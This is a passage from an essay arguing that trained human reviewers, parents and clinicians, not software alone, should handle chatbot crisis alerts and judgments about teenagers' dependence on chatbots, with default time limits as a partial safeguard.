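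A trained reviewer should decide whether to alert anyone outside the chat, except when an attempt is already under way. Reviewers are slower than software, they will dismiss some real crises, and the German specialists' ratings suggest that they will disagree most about serious cases. But nobody has yet shown that a newer model can do the job as well with teenagers' real conversations. If someone does, a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for reviewers. Until then, a family that gets a frightening message should be able to assume that a person has read what prompted it.

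In the hours after an alert, a young person needs an adult who knows them, if there is a safe one. A mother can tell whether a goodbye letter was written for the school play, and she can stay with her son until morning. Many of these adults will have noticed nothing before the alert, but a parent who missed a hidden sign can still act on a plain one. A clinician who phones when the alert goes out could help with the tasks that few parents have practised.

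Judging dependence also takes someone who can see the rest of the teenager's life. A boy who spends three hours a night with a chatbot may have replaced his friends with it, or may be using it to get through a few bad weeks after losing them. Software can count the hours but can't easily tell which is true. But leaving the judgment to families is a problem, because the company has an exact record of his use and may profit from it, while his parents can't see what he does behind a closed door. Default time limits partly address this, and an adult who knows the boy can then decide whether he needs an exception.
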